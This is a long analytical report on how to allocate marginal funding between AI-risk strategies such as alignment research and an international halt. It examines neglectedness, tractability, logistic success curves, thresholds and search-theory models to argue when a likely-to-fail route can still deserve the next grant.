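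This evidence covers counts of discoveries and approvals, not the probability of a single event such as a treaty. The curve also fits worst at the beginning and end of a field. Cotton-Barratt cites work by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who counted leading contributors to scientific fields and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation, which has a constant elasticity of 0.5, in young ones. If young fields generally behave this way, the usual neglectedness formula is least reliable for the routes it favours most.

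Funders don't always use the logarithmic curve either. According to *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility*, an EA Forum post, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy) treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but in 2021 it modelled GiveWell's returns as diminishing much more slowly. In that model, the value of the next dollar is proportional to x to the power −0.375, where x is the amount of money. Doubling the money lowers that value by 23%, compared with 50% on a logarithmic curve. If one of two otherwise identical routes had 50 times as much money as the other, the next dollar would be worth 50 times as much to the poorer route on the logarithmic curve, but only 4.3 times as much in the GiveWell model. That would lend some support to *Against neglectedness*, an essay which argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight.

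In a comment on the post, Cotton-Barratt tentatively suggested that the slower curve may suit areas with a great many slightly useful ways to spend money, but still leaned towards the logarithmic curve for research breakthroughs. By that reasoning, extra money might lose its value faster in alignment research than in public campaigning, though I haven't seen anyone measure either rate.

### How much tractability varies

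Thomas Kwa (2023) argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* that calling a neglected route hopeless, as people often do to dismiss it, is a much stronger claim than it sounds. In his example, Amy says that one cause is 300 times larger than another, and Bernard replies that it might also be 100 times less tractable.

If returns are logarithmic, and doubling the resources spent on a baseline problem gives a 10% chance of solving it, then a problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, for the same chance. Kwa thinks most problems that people can solve in principle are easier than that, and that humanity would have a much better than 10% chance of starting a Mars colony with a thousand times the current effort. A problem ten times more tractable than the baseline would almost certainly be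 solved by a single doubling of resources, and such opportunities are rare. So most problems are within a factor of ten of the baseline in tractability.

Suppose doubling alignment research adds 5 percentage points to its chance of success. If a treaty is a thousand times less tractable, doubling the work on it adds 0.005 points. On a logarithmic curve, even a thousandfold increase, or about ten doublings, would add only 0.05 points. Anyone who believes a treaty is that intractable must think a specific obstacle prevents more work from helping much.

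Kwa lists reasons why extra effort might achieve little. The problem may be impossible, as teleportation may be. Or there may be no plan of attack, so extra people wouldn't know what to do. He quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack them. Some alignment pessimists hold a similar view of current alignment methods, and some sceptics of a treaty think no government would accept one. The next doubling of effort may also achieve unusually little because returns aren't logarithmic, for instance if they follow an S-shaped curve and the strategy is still near the bottom.

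Some problems have no diminishing returns. Kwa's example is a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where each dollar pays for hauling away about the same amount. Inspecting a known number of data centres might be similar. The neglectedness factor is useless for such problems. MacAskill and colleagues show that when progress per dollar is constant, a one per cent increase in funding buys more progress as the total grows, so the problem seems to become more tractable simply because people have spent more on it. They suggest replacing neglectedness with "leverage", the progress made by the next unit of work divided by the average progress per unit over the whole problem. Leverage is 1 when returns are constant and falls as the easy work runs out, but calculating it requires knowing how much work the whole problem will take.

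A commenter under Kwa's post made a deeper objection. If a researcher will solve alignment after 20 years of work, today's work contributes both to "solve alignment" and to "solve the part that will be finished by tomorrow". The first problem is vastly more important than the second, but the same money has already been spent on both. Since the same work must do the same good per dollar under either description, the problems' tractabilities must also differ vastly. The commenter suspected that tractability seems stable because the world rarely leaves an important problem badly underfunded when work on it would be very cost-effective, and because the things people call problems tend to be of similar size.

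Kwa replied that logarithmic returns come from not knowing how hard a problem is, and that in this example we do know. This is a fair defence of the curve for a single problem of unknown difficulty, but it doesn't really explain why two problems of very different breadth should be similarly tractable, and the alignment and prevention routes are both very broad.

### What counts as part of the problem

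How people choose to draw a problem's boundaries can determine the result. A sceptic of these estimates, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2025, worried that people use them to make their existing opinions look more rigorous, and described several ways this can happen.

The approach may have an upper limit. The sceptic thinks that no amount of technical alignment research could bring the risk of rogue AI agents making the Earth uninhabitable close to zero. Suppose the alignment route's chance of success can't exceed 45%, perhaps because some developers would ignore the methods it produced. If the chance is already 40% and each doubling of effort adds 2 points, it reaches that limit after two and a half doublings. A tractability range based on what humanity could do with unlimited effort doesn't apply to an approach that can solve only part of the problem.

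Another mistake is to define the problem broadly when estimating importance and narrowly when estimating neglectedness. For instance, someone might credit a treaty campaign with the whole benefit of avoiding extinction but count only the budgets of a few non-profits as spending. If diplomats, government research on verification and past arms-control work also contribute, total spending is larger. In the worked comparison, another $280 million of relevant spending would eliminate B's 15-fold advantage. Someone who counts charitable grants for alignment but leaves out what AI companies spend makes the same mistake.

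When scoring neglectedness, 80,000 Hours usually counts only direct effort. It corrects for this by giving a lower solvability score to problems where most of the useful work happens indirectly, because other people will already have tried many of the promising approaches. This works if the scorer remembers to make the correction. 80,000 Hours also warns that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away, such as not caring about future generations.

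The sceptic's most worrying example is a "cause-stuffing pump". Suppose a project will vaccinate 100 people, and someone redefines the problem to include 100,000 others in a war zone whom the project can't reach. The problem becomes about 1,000 times as important and is still neglected. If tractability can't fall by more than a factor of 100, the project now looks at least ten times as good, although it will spend its money on the same 100 people. An AI campaigner could accidentally do the same by describing work on one country's reporting rules as work on a global halt.

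Defining a problem narrowly can also inflate its score. 80,000 Hours notes that fighting malaria will look better than global health as a whole, because malaria is an especially promising part of it. That difference is real, but it makes it unfair to compare a carefully chosen project with an entire field.

The sceptic trusts the method most for narrow, well-defined problems of a similar kind, such as malaria and diabetes. Alignment and an international halt are broad and speculative, and they differ from each other in structure. In such cases, the sceptic suggests sometimes skipping the three factors and asking what a particular sum of money would pay for and what would result.

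### Dickens's animal-welfare model

Michael Dickens first used the rule that neglected work is better, then replaced it with something more detailed. In September 2025 Dickens argued that an AI aligned with humans has perhaps an 80% chance of being good for animals, which leaves a 20% chance of a bad outcome. Work on making AI good for animals gets far less than 20% as much money as AI safety. If the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the money already invested, the animal work is more cost-effective. With 1% as much money, for example, it would be 20 times as cost-effective, and with no money the rule would make it infinitely cost-effective.

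In March 2026 Dickens published *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*. It compares work on getting a superintelligence to pursue any chosen goal safely with work on making sure that the goal includes animal welfare, on which people have so far spent approximately nothing. The animal work matters only if someone solves the general problem and the resulting AI wouldn't have treated animals well anyway. Most of the inputs are intuitions:

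| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of solving alignment in general | $1 billion to $1 trillion |
| Chance that general alignment succeeds | 12% |
| How much cheaper the animal problem is | 3 to 30 times |
| Extra work that each dollar of animal work attracts | 1 to 10 times |
| Chance that an aligned AI is good for animals by default | 70% |
| Badness of the bad outcome for animals, relative to the goodness of the good one | 0.01 to 0.1 |

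The model's central result is that a dollar makes 1.7 times as much progress on the animal problem as on general alignment (90% interval 0.22 to 5.1), after allowing for the cases where that progress wouldn't matter. A rough reconstruction gives nearly the same figure. If the two "times" ranges are lognormal, their averages are about 12 and 4, and 12 × 4 × 12% × 30% is about 1.7. For animal welfare alone, the animal work comes out 2.7 times as good, with an interval from 0.34 to 7.9.

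The earlier rule could have given an advantage of 20 or more, but Dickens now calls the comparison a close call. The main reason is that the new model assumes constant returns, so the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total cost of solving the problem and doesn't fall as more is spent. Neglectedness affects the result only through the assumption that early animal work attracts more people to the field, while general alignment is too well known for that to matter. When Dickens removes this assumption by setting its multiplier to 1, general alignment becomes 1.5 times as good for animals as the animal-focused work.

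Dickens admits in a footnote that what matters is the probability that extra funding tips the problem from unsolved to solved. Modelling that directly "made the math weird", so the model credits every dollar equally. It therefore measures an average effect, and if returns diminish, it probably undervalues the first dollars spent on animals compared with later dollars spent on alignment. Dividing by past spending errs in the other direction, because it makes the first dollar infinitely valuable. The true advantage of being neglected presumably lies between these estimates, but finding it would require estimating how the first few million dollars change the chance of success.

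## Thresholds and steep or flat success curves

On a logarithmic curve, a route's first dollars are its most valuable. With some routes, though, it seems that early work achieves almost nothing, then a fairly small push makes success likely, and after that more work hardly matters. In these cases the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so the value of extra effort depends on where a route lies on the curve.

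### The logistic curve

Yudkowsky brought this picture into the argument over AI strategy in 2022. He thought humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence was so near the bottom of the "logistic success curve" that doubling it would only take it "from 0% to 0%". The logistic curve is the most common formula for an S shape:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + aE))

Here E is the extra effort, b fixes the chance of success without it, and a is how strongly effort moves the outcome. If you plot log-odds (the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the S becomes a straight line, b + aE. Each unit of effort therefore adds the same amount to the log-odds. It doesn't add the same amount to the probability, where the slope is

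dP/dE = a × P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and about 0.02 when P is 2%, so the same work raises the chance of success about 13 times as much at 50% as at 2%. Doubling the odds is always the same distance in log-odds, but its effect on the probability varies a lot:

| Chance before | Odds before | Chance after doubling the odds | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 2.0% | 1.0 points |
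| 20% | 1 to 4 | 33.3% | 13.3 points |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 points |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 88.9% | 8.9 points |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 99.5% | 0.5 points |

This is the strongest formal argument against long shots. But it counts equally against routes that are nearly certain to work, because P(1 − P) is the same at 98% as at 2%. Someone who gives alignment a 98% chance of success has as much reason to work on something else as someone who gives it 2%.

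The factor of 13 also assumes that a step in log-odds costs the same on both routes. In the previous section's comparison, A had a 40% chance and $1 billion, and B had a 2% chance and $20 million. Suppose each doubling of funding adds the same amount to either route's log-odds. A doubling then raises A's chance 12 times as much as B's, but a dollar is 50 times as large relative to B's budget, so the next dollar still raises B's chance about four times as much as A's.

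Karnofsky disagreed with Yudkowsky about where humanity is on the curve. In a 2023 reply, *Success without dignity*, he put the chance of avoiding an AI takeover above 10%, even if the AI safety field stopped growing and had no surprising insights. The curve is four to five times as steep at 10% as at 2%. Karnofsky thought marginal effort is most valuable in situations like this one, where things could go many different ways.

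In 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, said it would probably prioritize policy and communications over research. Pessimism about alignment can't justify this shift by itself. If a treaty also has a 2% chance of success, it is on an equally flat part of the curve, so switching makes sense only if there is some reason to think that progress on a treaty takes less effort or that its chance of success is higher.

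In the lower half of the curve, returns increase. A route that starts with a 2% chance of success gains about 2 percentage points the first time its odds double, then 4, 6, 11, 15 and 17 with each further doubling. A donor who can pay for all six doublings adds about 55 points, an average of about 9 per doubling, compared with 2 for a donor who can pay for only the first.

This can be a reason to concentrate money instead of spreading it. Suppose there are six independent routes, each with a 2% chance of success, and any one would be enough. Doubling the odds of all six once gives a 21% chance that at least one works, while doubling the odds of a single route six times gives 61%. With diminishing returns, spreading the money would usually do better. The 61% depends on the later doublings costing no more than the first, which is unlikely if the route runs short of good people or ideas.

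### Measuring progress in log-odds

Yudkowsky proposed judging projects by how much they raise the log-odds of human survival, and called the unit "dignity". Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, rejected most of Yudkowsky's factual claims but liked the unit, partly because people with very different views of the overall risk can use it to agree about progress.

Christiano imagined a great research success on a problem that he and Yudkowsky both considered important. He might lower his estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, while Yudkowsky might go from 99% to 98%. The gain is ten percentage points for Christiano and one for Yudkowsky, but the odds of survival roughly double in both cases, from 4:1 to 9:1 for Christiano and from 1:99 to 1:49 for Yudkowsky. They therefore agree about how much the research achieved and disagree only about how high the risk was without it.

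Another participant compared this to picking a combination lock in the dark. Learning one digit makes a random guess at the rest ten times as likely to open the lock, whether it has three dials or ten.

The comparison works only if both people think they have found a real digit. Pessimists about alignment often think a popular line of research won't help with superintelligence at all, and switching to log-odds doesn't settle whether they're right.

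Christiano also gave a reason why equal work might add equal log-odds. Suppose alignment succeeds if the quality of the research passes some threshold T. The quality people achieve is an average, m, plus or minus some luck, and the luck follows a logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped. Then

log-odds of success = (m − T) ÷ s

where s measures how much luck varies. Research that raises m by one unit adds 1/s to the log-odds wherever the threshold is. An optimist and a pessimist can disagree about T and still agree about that.

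The result depends on the assumed distribution of luck. Howes points out in *Defence from extinction and log-odds* that people use the log-odds transformation mostly for mathematical convenience, which doesn't make it realistic. If luck follows a normal distribution, a unit of quality adds 8 times as much to the probability at 50% as at 2%, compared with 13 times under log-odds. With a Cauchy distribution, which makes extreme luck much more common, the ratio is about 250. All three curves are steepest in the middle, so the long shot is at a disadvantage on each of them, but the size of the disadvantage depends partly on an assumption about luck that nobody has tested.

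Log-odds make a poor goal even if they are a good measure of progress. One critic of Yudkowsky's proposal compared a 0.5% chance of survival with a coin toss between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. Anyone who wants humanity to survive should take the coin toss, because it gives a 0.55% chance overall. But its average log-odds are equivalent to only a 0.32% chance, so someone maximising expected log-odds would take the 0.5% chance instead.

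The same person could also give something up to avoid information. Learning how the coin landed, when nothing else depends on it, leaves the overall chance of survival at 0.55% but lowers the expected log-odds. Above 50%, someone following the rule makes the opposite mistake and favours gambles. They would choose a coin toss between 99% and 99.9% chances of survival over a fixed 99.5% chance, although the toss gives only 99.45% overall.

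Yudkowsky replied that he plays for plain probability in the long run and for log-odds in the short run. Similarly, a gambler with many bets ahead stakes only part of the bankroll each time, and turns down a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the money and a 49% chance of losing it all, because going broke would rule out any later bets. Playing for log-odds in the short run makes sense if people expect many more chances to improve the odds and no chances to gain a large amount of probability at once, but it is bad advice for someone making a single large grant.

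Yudkowsky talked of dignity partly to guard against wishful thinking. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts log-odds as a goal for the sake of argument but finds the framing demotivating.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Cotton-Barratt's case for logarithmic returns, with its unknown threshold D, also shows why a route's overall chance and its marginal effect can come apart. In the model in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, if people expect to spend x in total,

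overall chance of success = probability that D is at or below x

marginal effect = probability density of D just above x

The overall chance of success depends on how likely the threshold is to be within reach of the effort people already expect to make, while the effect of a little extra effort depends only on how likely the threshold is to be slightly beyond that reach.

Two hypothetical routes have $100 million each, so neither is more neglected. For each route, the threshold is equally likely to fall within any doubling in the stated range.

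| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected spending | $100 million | $100 million |
| Range for the threshold | $1 million to $1 billion | $95 million to $200 million |
| Overall chance of success | 67% | 7% |
| Gain from another $10 million | 1.4 points | 12.8 points |

A has probably passed its threshold, but if it hasn't, the threshold could be far away. B probably hasn't passed its threshold but must be fairly close to it. The next $10 million therefore raises B's chance of success about nine times as much as A's.

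B is the better choice only because the range of its possible thresholds is narrow. If its threshold could be anywhere from $95 million to $1 trillion, the extra $10 million would add only 1.0 points to its chance of success, and A would be the better choice. Both versions of B are unlikely to succeed on their current budgets, but only the version with the narrow range would probably succeed with a little more money.

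The second version illustrates a warning in *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) about how people argue for joining a large effort. They estimate that the world will fall slightly short of solving a problem and conclude that the effort will make the difference. With $100 million committed and an estimated threshold of $105 million, another $10 million appears to turn certain failure into certain success. But a small extra amount adds less when the range of possible thresholds is wider. If the threshold could be anywhere between $10 million and $1 billion, the $10 million raises the chance of success by 2 percentage points.

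Cotton-Barratt replied that a point estimate can also make extra work look less useful than it is. If the best guess for the threshold were $500 million, an extra $10 million would seem useless, but with the same wide range it would still raise the chance of success by 2 percentage points. finm agreed. So a best guess that a route will fall far short doesn't prove that extra work on it is futile. finm recommends "moderate fatalism" about such problems, which means expecting that your work probably won't decide the outcome but doing it anyway if a small chance of deciding it is worth enough.

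Sometimes part of the difficulty is known. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a project that combines a task of unknown difficulty with 1,000 units of predictable, repetitive work. The project can't succeed with less than 1,000 units of work, so its success curve is flat up to that point. An international halt might be similar if it needs a working inspection system before any government will sign. If that system would cost at least $300 million and the whole budget will be $100 million, another $10 million wouldn't raise the chance of success, but another $300 million might raise it a lot. A small donor would need to know whether others will supply the rest.

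*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who can keep inventing new approaches but doesn't know which ones are sound or how hard the problem is. Failure is therefore hard to interpret, because the cause might be a bad approach or a hard problem.

Suppose an approach has a 50% chance of being sound and the problem has a 50% chance of being easy. A sound approach would have worked by now with 90% probability on an easy problem and 10% on a hard one. If the approach fails, the chance that it is sound falls to 33%. If a second approach fails after the same amount of work, the chance that the first is sound rises to 38%, because the problem now looks harder and the first failure is weaker evidence against the first approach. This is why the best strategy in Wu's model sometimes returns to abandoned approaches, which it never does when the difficulty is known. Twenty years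 of disappointing alignment research could therefore be evidence against alignment in general without being strong evidence against each idea people have tried.

### Swing states

Presidential campaigns in the United States focus their effort on states where the outcome is close, rather than states they are most likely to win. They do this because the candidate with the most votes in a state gets all its electoral votes in nearly every state. A campaign gains no electoral votes by winning California by three million votes instead of two million.

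Strömberg (2008), in *How the Electoral College Influences Campaigns and Policy*, modelled how candidates should divide their time to maximise their chance of winning the election. They should visit states that are likely to be both decisive nationally and very close. The correlation between the model's recommended visits and candidates' actual visits was 0.9 in both 2000 and 2004.

A state's being decisive corresponds to Birnbaum importance, and a close vote there corresponds to a high density at the threshold. A candidate's chance of winning the state matters only through those two things. According to Strömberg (2024), in *The Electoral College*, California received 12% of visits in 1976 and New York 10%, but neither received any in 2020, when it was clear in advance who would win both. Candidates can hope to move a state's vote by only a few per cent, so they regularly ignore three states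 out of four.

Strömberg found that inequality in visits per voter more than doubled between 1976 and 2020. He attributes this partly to growing political differences between states and partly to better polls. To see the effect of polls in a threshold model, suppose a forecast gives a candidate 50% of the vote in one state and 60% in another. If forecast errors are normally distributed and typically 6 points, an exact tie is about 4 times as likely in the first state as in the second. If the errors are typically 3 points, it is about 260 times as likely.

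People choosing between AI routes have nothing as informative as a poll. Their estimates have such large errors that they can't dismiss many routes as safe or hopeless, so they can justify only smaller differences in marginal effect between routes. The study shows how candidates behave, including that people whose careers depend on one uncertain outcome can ignore places where they are almost sure to win. It doesn't measure how many votes a visit wins.

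### When the outcome may already be settled

Extra effort may matter little even when the odds of success are even. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) gives the example of a bill before a city council. In one version, the council members are undecided and the bill has an even chance. In the other, the mayor has already decided and most of the council will follow, but you don't know which way. You would still give the bill an even chance, but lobbying looks much less useful.

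The research group models this by assuming that a unit of effort always moves the log-odds by the same amount, a, while the true chance of success, p, is unknown. If m is the average of the possible values of p, then

expected gain from a unit of effort = a × [m(1 − m) − variance of p]

When the council is undecided, p is 50% and the bracket is 0.25. If the mayor's decision has left p at either 2% or 98%, m is still 50%, but the bracket is 0.02. Lobbying is then a thirteenth as useful, because the bill is on a flat part of the curve either way.

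Views of alignment can have this form. In *Success without dignity*, Karnofsky says that aligning roughly human-level AI could plausibly be easy or "fiendishly hard". Someone who gives alignment a 50% chance of success for reasons like these should expect less from extra alignment work than one would infer from the 50% alone.

The correction can narrow the gap between a likely route and a long shot. Suppose B has a 2% chance of success because there is a 4% chance that it is a toss-up and a 96% chance that it is hopeless. Its bracket is then 0.01, about half what it would be if p were known to be 2%. If A's chance is equally likely to be 2% or 98%, its bracket is about 0.02, less than a tenth of what it would be if p were known to be 50%. A's advantage over B therefore falls from about 13-fold to about 2-fold. If B's true chance were instead either 0% or 100%, extra effort on it would achieve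 nothing.

Forethought applied the model to "flourishing", meaning the chance that humanity reaches a mostly great future if it survives. Allowing for uncertainty about the true chance reduced the expected effect of extra work by about 60%. The reduction was smaller for survival, because events such as nuclear near misses give more evidence about it. After the adjustment, survival work looked about twice as promising relative to flourishing work as it had before.

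According to the essay, the penalty was surprisingly small for outcomes that seemed almost settled. The essay also warns that *a* varies enormously between problems, and that the formula fails if *a* depends on *p*. A treaty campaign that looks hopeless might have a high *a* because few people have tried the obvious steps. In that case, the bracket alone would be a bad guide to where to spend money.

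### Which routes have thresholds?

Treaties and laws look like the clearest cases of thresholds. finm treats policy change as all-or-nothing because a bill either passes or doesn't. An international halt may face a further threshold after adoption. If one country with enough chips and researchers stays out, the others may have little reason to stay in, so an agreement that covers most of the world's AI development could achieve much less than a proportional share of what a full halt would.

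Some people think the whole prevention route works like this. *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* discusses a critic who liked the book's warning about superintelligence but found its policy demands unreasonable. The critic wanted campaigners to ask for politically acceptable measures, since even a 1% reduction in risk is worth having. The post answers that compromise makes sense only if the acceptable measures substantially improve the odds, which is not how Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book, see the situation. If modest rules leave the world just as likely to build a misaligned superintelligence, passing more of them does not reduce the risk.

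A campaign can easily confuse the chance of getting a weak treaty with the chance of getting a strong one. finm describes a box that contains one of two puzzles, chosen by a coin toss. One pays $1,000 but has less than a 0.1% chance of being solved, and the other pays $1 and is trivial. An attempt is worth less than $1, because the large prize comes only with the tiny chance. Multiplying the average prize, about $500, by the average chance of success, about 50%, would wrongly give $250. Similarly, if governments will sign only a weak treaty and only a strong one would help, multiplying the chance that they sign something by the value of a strong treaty greatly overstates what the campaign can achieve.

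Karnofsky's 2023 "playbook" starts from the opposite assumption. He contrasted it with a plan, which fails by default unless people reach several difficult goals. The playbook is a set of measures that each help a little if they go slightly well and a lot if they go very well, even if people neglect the others. It has four parts: alignment research, standards and monitoring, a successful but careful AI company, and information security. (Karnofsky considered the third the riskiest, and disclosed that his wife is the president of Anthropic.)

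His account of standards shows how a policy route might avoid depending on a single threshold. A few companies first adopt a voluntary, vague rule against deploying systems with dangerous abilities unless they can show that the systems are secure and aligned. Companies can find ways around the rule, but it still gives them some reason to slow down and invest in safety. If it catches on, other companies may come under pressure to join, and governments may later copy it into law. Eventually one or more powerful governments might enforce it abroad, with or without a treaty. Each stage helps somewhat even if the next never comes. Similarly, security that makes a model take months to steal is useful even if a determined government would eventually succeed.

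Partial measures can lose some of their effect when companies respond to them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models AI companies that divide their computing power between research, safety and customers while racing for a prize. When every company in the model must spend 25% on safety, they put the remaining 75% into research, compared with 50% before. Risk still falls, but by less than it would if they hadn't sped up. Companies also race faster when safety work becomes more productive, which cancels 26–34% of the gain. Because most of that gain remains, the model is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to a threshold below which nothing helps. The model doesn't establish whether real companies would react as strongly.

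Alignment research might also have a threshold. A method that works on human-level systems but fails on far more capable ones could leave the final danger almost unchanged. Karnofsky argues that safe human-level systems could do a great deal of further alignment research and help people monitor other AI projects. If he is right, such a method could still improve the odds, provided people have enough time to use that help before much more capable systems arrive.

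## Why a route that will probably fail can still come first

Someone can expect a treaty campaign to fail and still want the next grant to go to it. The reasoning has four premises:

1. The aim is the highest possible chance of a good outcome.
2. The next unit of effort should go wherever it raises that chance most.
3. How much it raises the chance depends on the slope of a route's success curve, not on how high the curve already is.
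4. A route with a low chance of success can have a steeper slope than a route with a high chance.

If all four are true, a route that will probably fail can be the best place for the next unit of effort, though it isn't necessarily. Many long shots are poor uses of effort, so anyone who wants to back a particular one still has to show that extra effort would greatly improve its chance of success.

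### Testing the premises

Hardly anyone objects to a higher chance of a good outcome, but people have other aims too. A researcher might refuse to work for a company that is racing to build superintelligence, even if taking the job would improve the odds. People also disagree about what counts as good. Suppose someone thinks aligned superintelligence would improve on catastrophe twice as much as a permanent halt would. For that person, raising the chance of aligned superintelligence by one percentage point is worth as much as raising the chance of a permanent halt by two, and comparing probabilities alone would give the wrong answer.

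Premise 2 treats effort as interchangeable. Money can go to any strategy, but a machine learning expert may add far more to alignment research than to a treaty campaign, even if a typical recruit would add more to the campaign. The premise also leaves out later gains when each unit of effort adds more than the last, as happens at the bottom of an S-shaped curve.

Premise 3 is true almost by definition. If a route's chance of success is low because we doubt it can work at all, and not just because it has received little effort so far, the low chance is still evidence that extra effort would do little to raise it.

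Premise 4 needs only one coherent example, and a model that the US Navy used for finding submarines provides it.

### A search for the route that works

The mathematician Bernard Koopman helped the Navy work out how to divide a search between areas of sea that might contain an enemy submarine or a downed pilot. His later paper, *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953), addressed the wider problem of splitting limited effort between two related tasks. *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) describes Koopman's simplest model, in which an object lies in one of two regions and the searcher knows how likely each one is. If the regions are the same size, a searcher who spends effort x in the right region finds the object with probability 1 − e^(−x). Each extra unit of effort adds less to this probability because a searcher moving at random keeps crossing ground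 already covered.

Now replace the regions with routes. Suppose there is a 50% chance that route A can work, a 5% chance that route B can, and a 45% chance that neither can. They can't both work, so their gains never overlap. With effort a on route A and b on route B,

P = 0.50 × (1 − e^(−a)) + 0.05 × (1 − e^(−b))

The slopes are 0.50e^(−a) for A and 0.05e^(−b) for B. A's slope is ten times as steep at first, so all the initial effort should go to A. After ln 10 units, or about 2.3, A's slope has fallen to B's. The best plan then splits each additional unit equally between A and B, which keeps their slopes equal.

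| Total effort | Spent on A | Spent on B | A's chance of success | B's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 31.6% | 0% |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 0 | 45.0% | 0% |
| 4 | 3.15 | 0.85 | 47.9% | 2.9% |
| 6 | 4.15 | 1.85 | 49.2% | 4.2% |

A is far more likely to succeed in every row, but B gets half of the later effort because of what each route has left to gain. In this model, a route's slope equals the chance that it can work at all minus the chance of success it already has. After 2.3 units, A has 45 of its possible 50 points and B has none of its possible 5, so each has 5 left to gain.

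The difference is larger when other people have already committed too much to A. If they will spend 4 units on it whatever happens, A has a 49% chance of success and less than one point left to gain. All of the next 1.7 units should then go to B. The first whole unit adds 3.2 points if it goes to B and 0.6 if it goes to A.

Waiting to see whether A works before turning to B would not improve how the effort is divided. Someone who has watched 2.3 units of work on A fail should lower the chance that A can work from 50% to 9%, and raise B's from 5% to 9%. That person now considers the routes equally likely to work, while someone planning in advance still considers A much more likely. But both would divide the next unit in the same way. Koopman showed, as Engler reports, that replanning after a failed search leads to the same total effort in each region as planning for the full amount at the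 start.

B's exact chance of being workable has a surprisingly small effect on when its turn comes. If that chance were 0.5% instead of 5%, work on B should start after 4.6 units instead of 2.3. (It would also be worth much less, since B could then never add more than half a point.)

The shape of the curve is a bigger assumption. Engler mentions a 1961 extension by Jacques de Guenin, who considered the exponential formula adequate for military searches but not for mine prospecting or oil exploration. There is no particular reason to think the formula describes diplomacy, and it cannot represent thresholds.

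### When a long shot should come first of all

In Koopman's example, B has to wait its turn. It can go first if work on it pays off quickly enough. David Blackwell solved a version of this problem in which someone has hidden an object in one of several boxes, and a look in the right box can miss it. According to Lidbetter (2025), in *A Review of Minimum Cost Box Searching Games*, the way to find the object in the shortest expected time is always to look next in the box with the highest score:

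score = chance that the object is there × chance that a look would find it ÷ time the look takes

The searcher updates the first of these chances after every failed look.

Suppose an object has a 90% chance of being in box A and a 10% chance of being in box B. Searching A once takes ten days and finds the object 20% of the time if it is there. Searching B once takes one day and finds it 90% of the time if it is there. The chance of finding the object per day of searching is 0.09 for B and 0.018 for A, so the searcher should try B first. If that fails, the chance that the object is in B drops to about 1%, and the searcher should search A four times before trying B again. The two boxes would be equally good places to start if the object had a 98% chance of being in A.

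*Discrete Sequential Search* (Black, 1965) gives a short proof of Blackwell's rule. Black draws each look as a triangle whose height is the chance that it finds the object and whose base is its cost. Every plan with a finite expected cost contains the same triangles in a different order, and putting the steepest ones first minimizes the expected cost. A searcher has to take the looks in each box in sequence, and this order allows that because each look in a box is less steep than the one before. If returns increased, a steep third look could follow a shallow first one, and a searcher who always took the steepest available look might never reach it. Premise 2 is likewise safe if returns diminish, but not otherwise.

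*A Problem in Optimal Search and Stop* lets the searcher give up, and proves that if the reward is the same wherever the object is, the best strategy is always to search a box with the highest score or stop. It never searches a lower-scoring box, even one more likely to hold the object. By analogy, a funder who decides that the route with the steepest slope isn't worth the money has a reason to stop funding work on AI risk altogether, but not to fund a route that is more likely to succeed but has a flatter slope.

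### Paying to find out

So far, this report has considered only how effort can make a route succeed. Effort can also help people learn which route to back, which is a reason to run tests of unlikely routes when those tests take little effort.

In the earlier example of the 50% and 5% routes, with no units used yet and a budget of 2, all of the budget should go to A if there is no test, for a 43.2% chance of success. Suppose a test using 0.05 units would reveal for certain whether B can work. There is a 95% chance it would show that B cannot work, in which case the remaining 1.95 units would go to A. If it showed that B can work, they would all go to B, where they would have an 86% chance of success. The test raises the overall chance to 47.2%, a gain of about 4 points for a fortieth of the budget. The same 0.05 units would have added about a third of a point as ordinary work on A, and less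 on B.

In this example, the test is worth running if it uses up to 0.46 units, nearly a quarter of the budget, even though it will almost certainly show that B is hopeless. A test that missed a workable B half the time, but never wrongly showed that B was workable, would still add 1.8 points if it used as much of the budget as the original test.

A small agreement on inspecting data centres might test whether rival governments can verify a larger one. But the test is useful only if somebody would act on the result, and nobody would if A's funders carried on regardless and B got no more money after good news. A small agreement might also succeed because little was at stake, and leave people too hopeful about a halt.

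### When the argument fails

The argument does not support a route that has no plan, although paying a few people to look for one may be worthwhile. It also does not support a small donation that would leave a route far below its threshold.

A steep slope can also be misleading when work on one route damages another. In the report's first table, $10 million for route B raised the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points. Suppose B's campaigners made enemies at AI companies, and this lowered A's chance from 60% to 59.9%. If the routes are independent and either would be enough, that loss would cancel about 95% of the gain. Nobody could measure a change that small in A's chance, so B's advantage could disappear unnoticed.

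The risk is also asymmetrical. Route A is large, well funded and likely to succeed, so damage from B can matter even if it reduces A's chance of success by only a small proportion. The same proportional damage from A to B would make little difference because B's chance is already low.

### Playing to your outs

Jeffrey Ladish's *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* turns a similar idea into advice for people who think humanity is losing. In the card game Magic: The Gathering, an "out" is a card, or a mistake by the opponent, that would still let a losing player win. A player who is far behind should plan around an out, however unlikely, because trying only to lose more slowly will almost always end in a loss.

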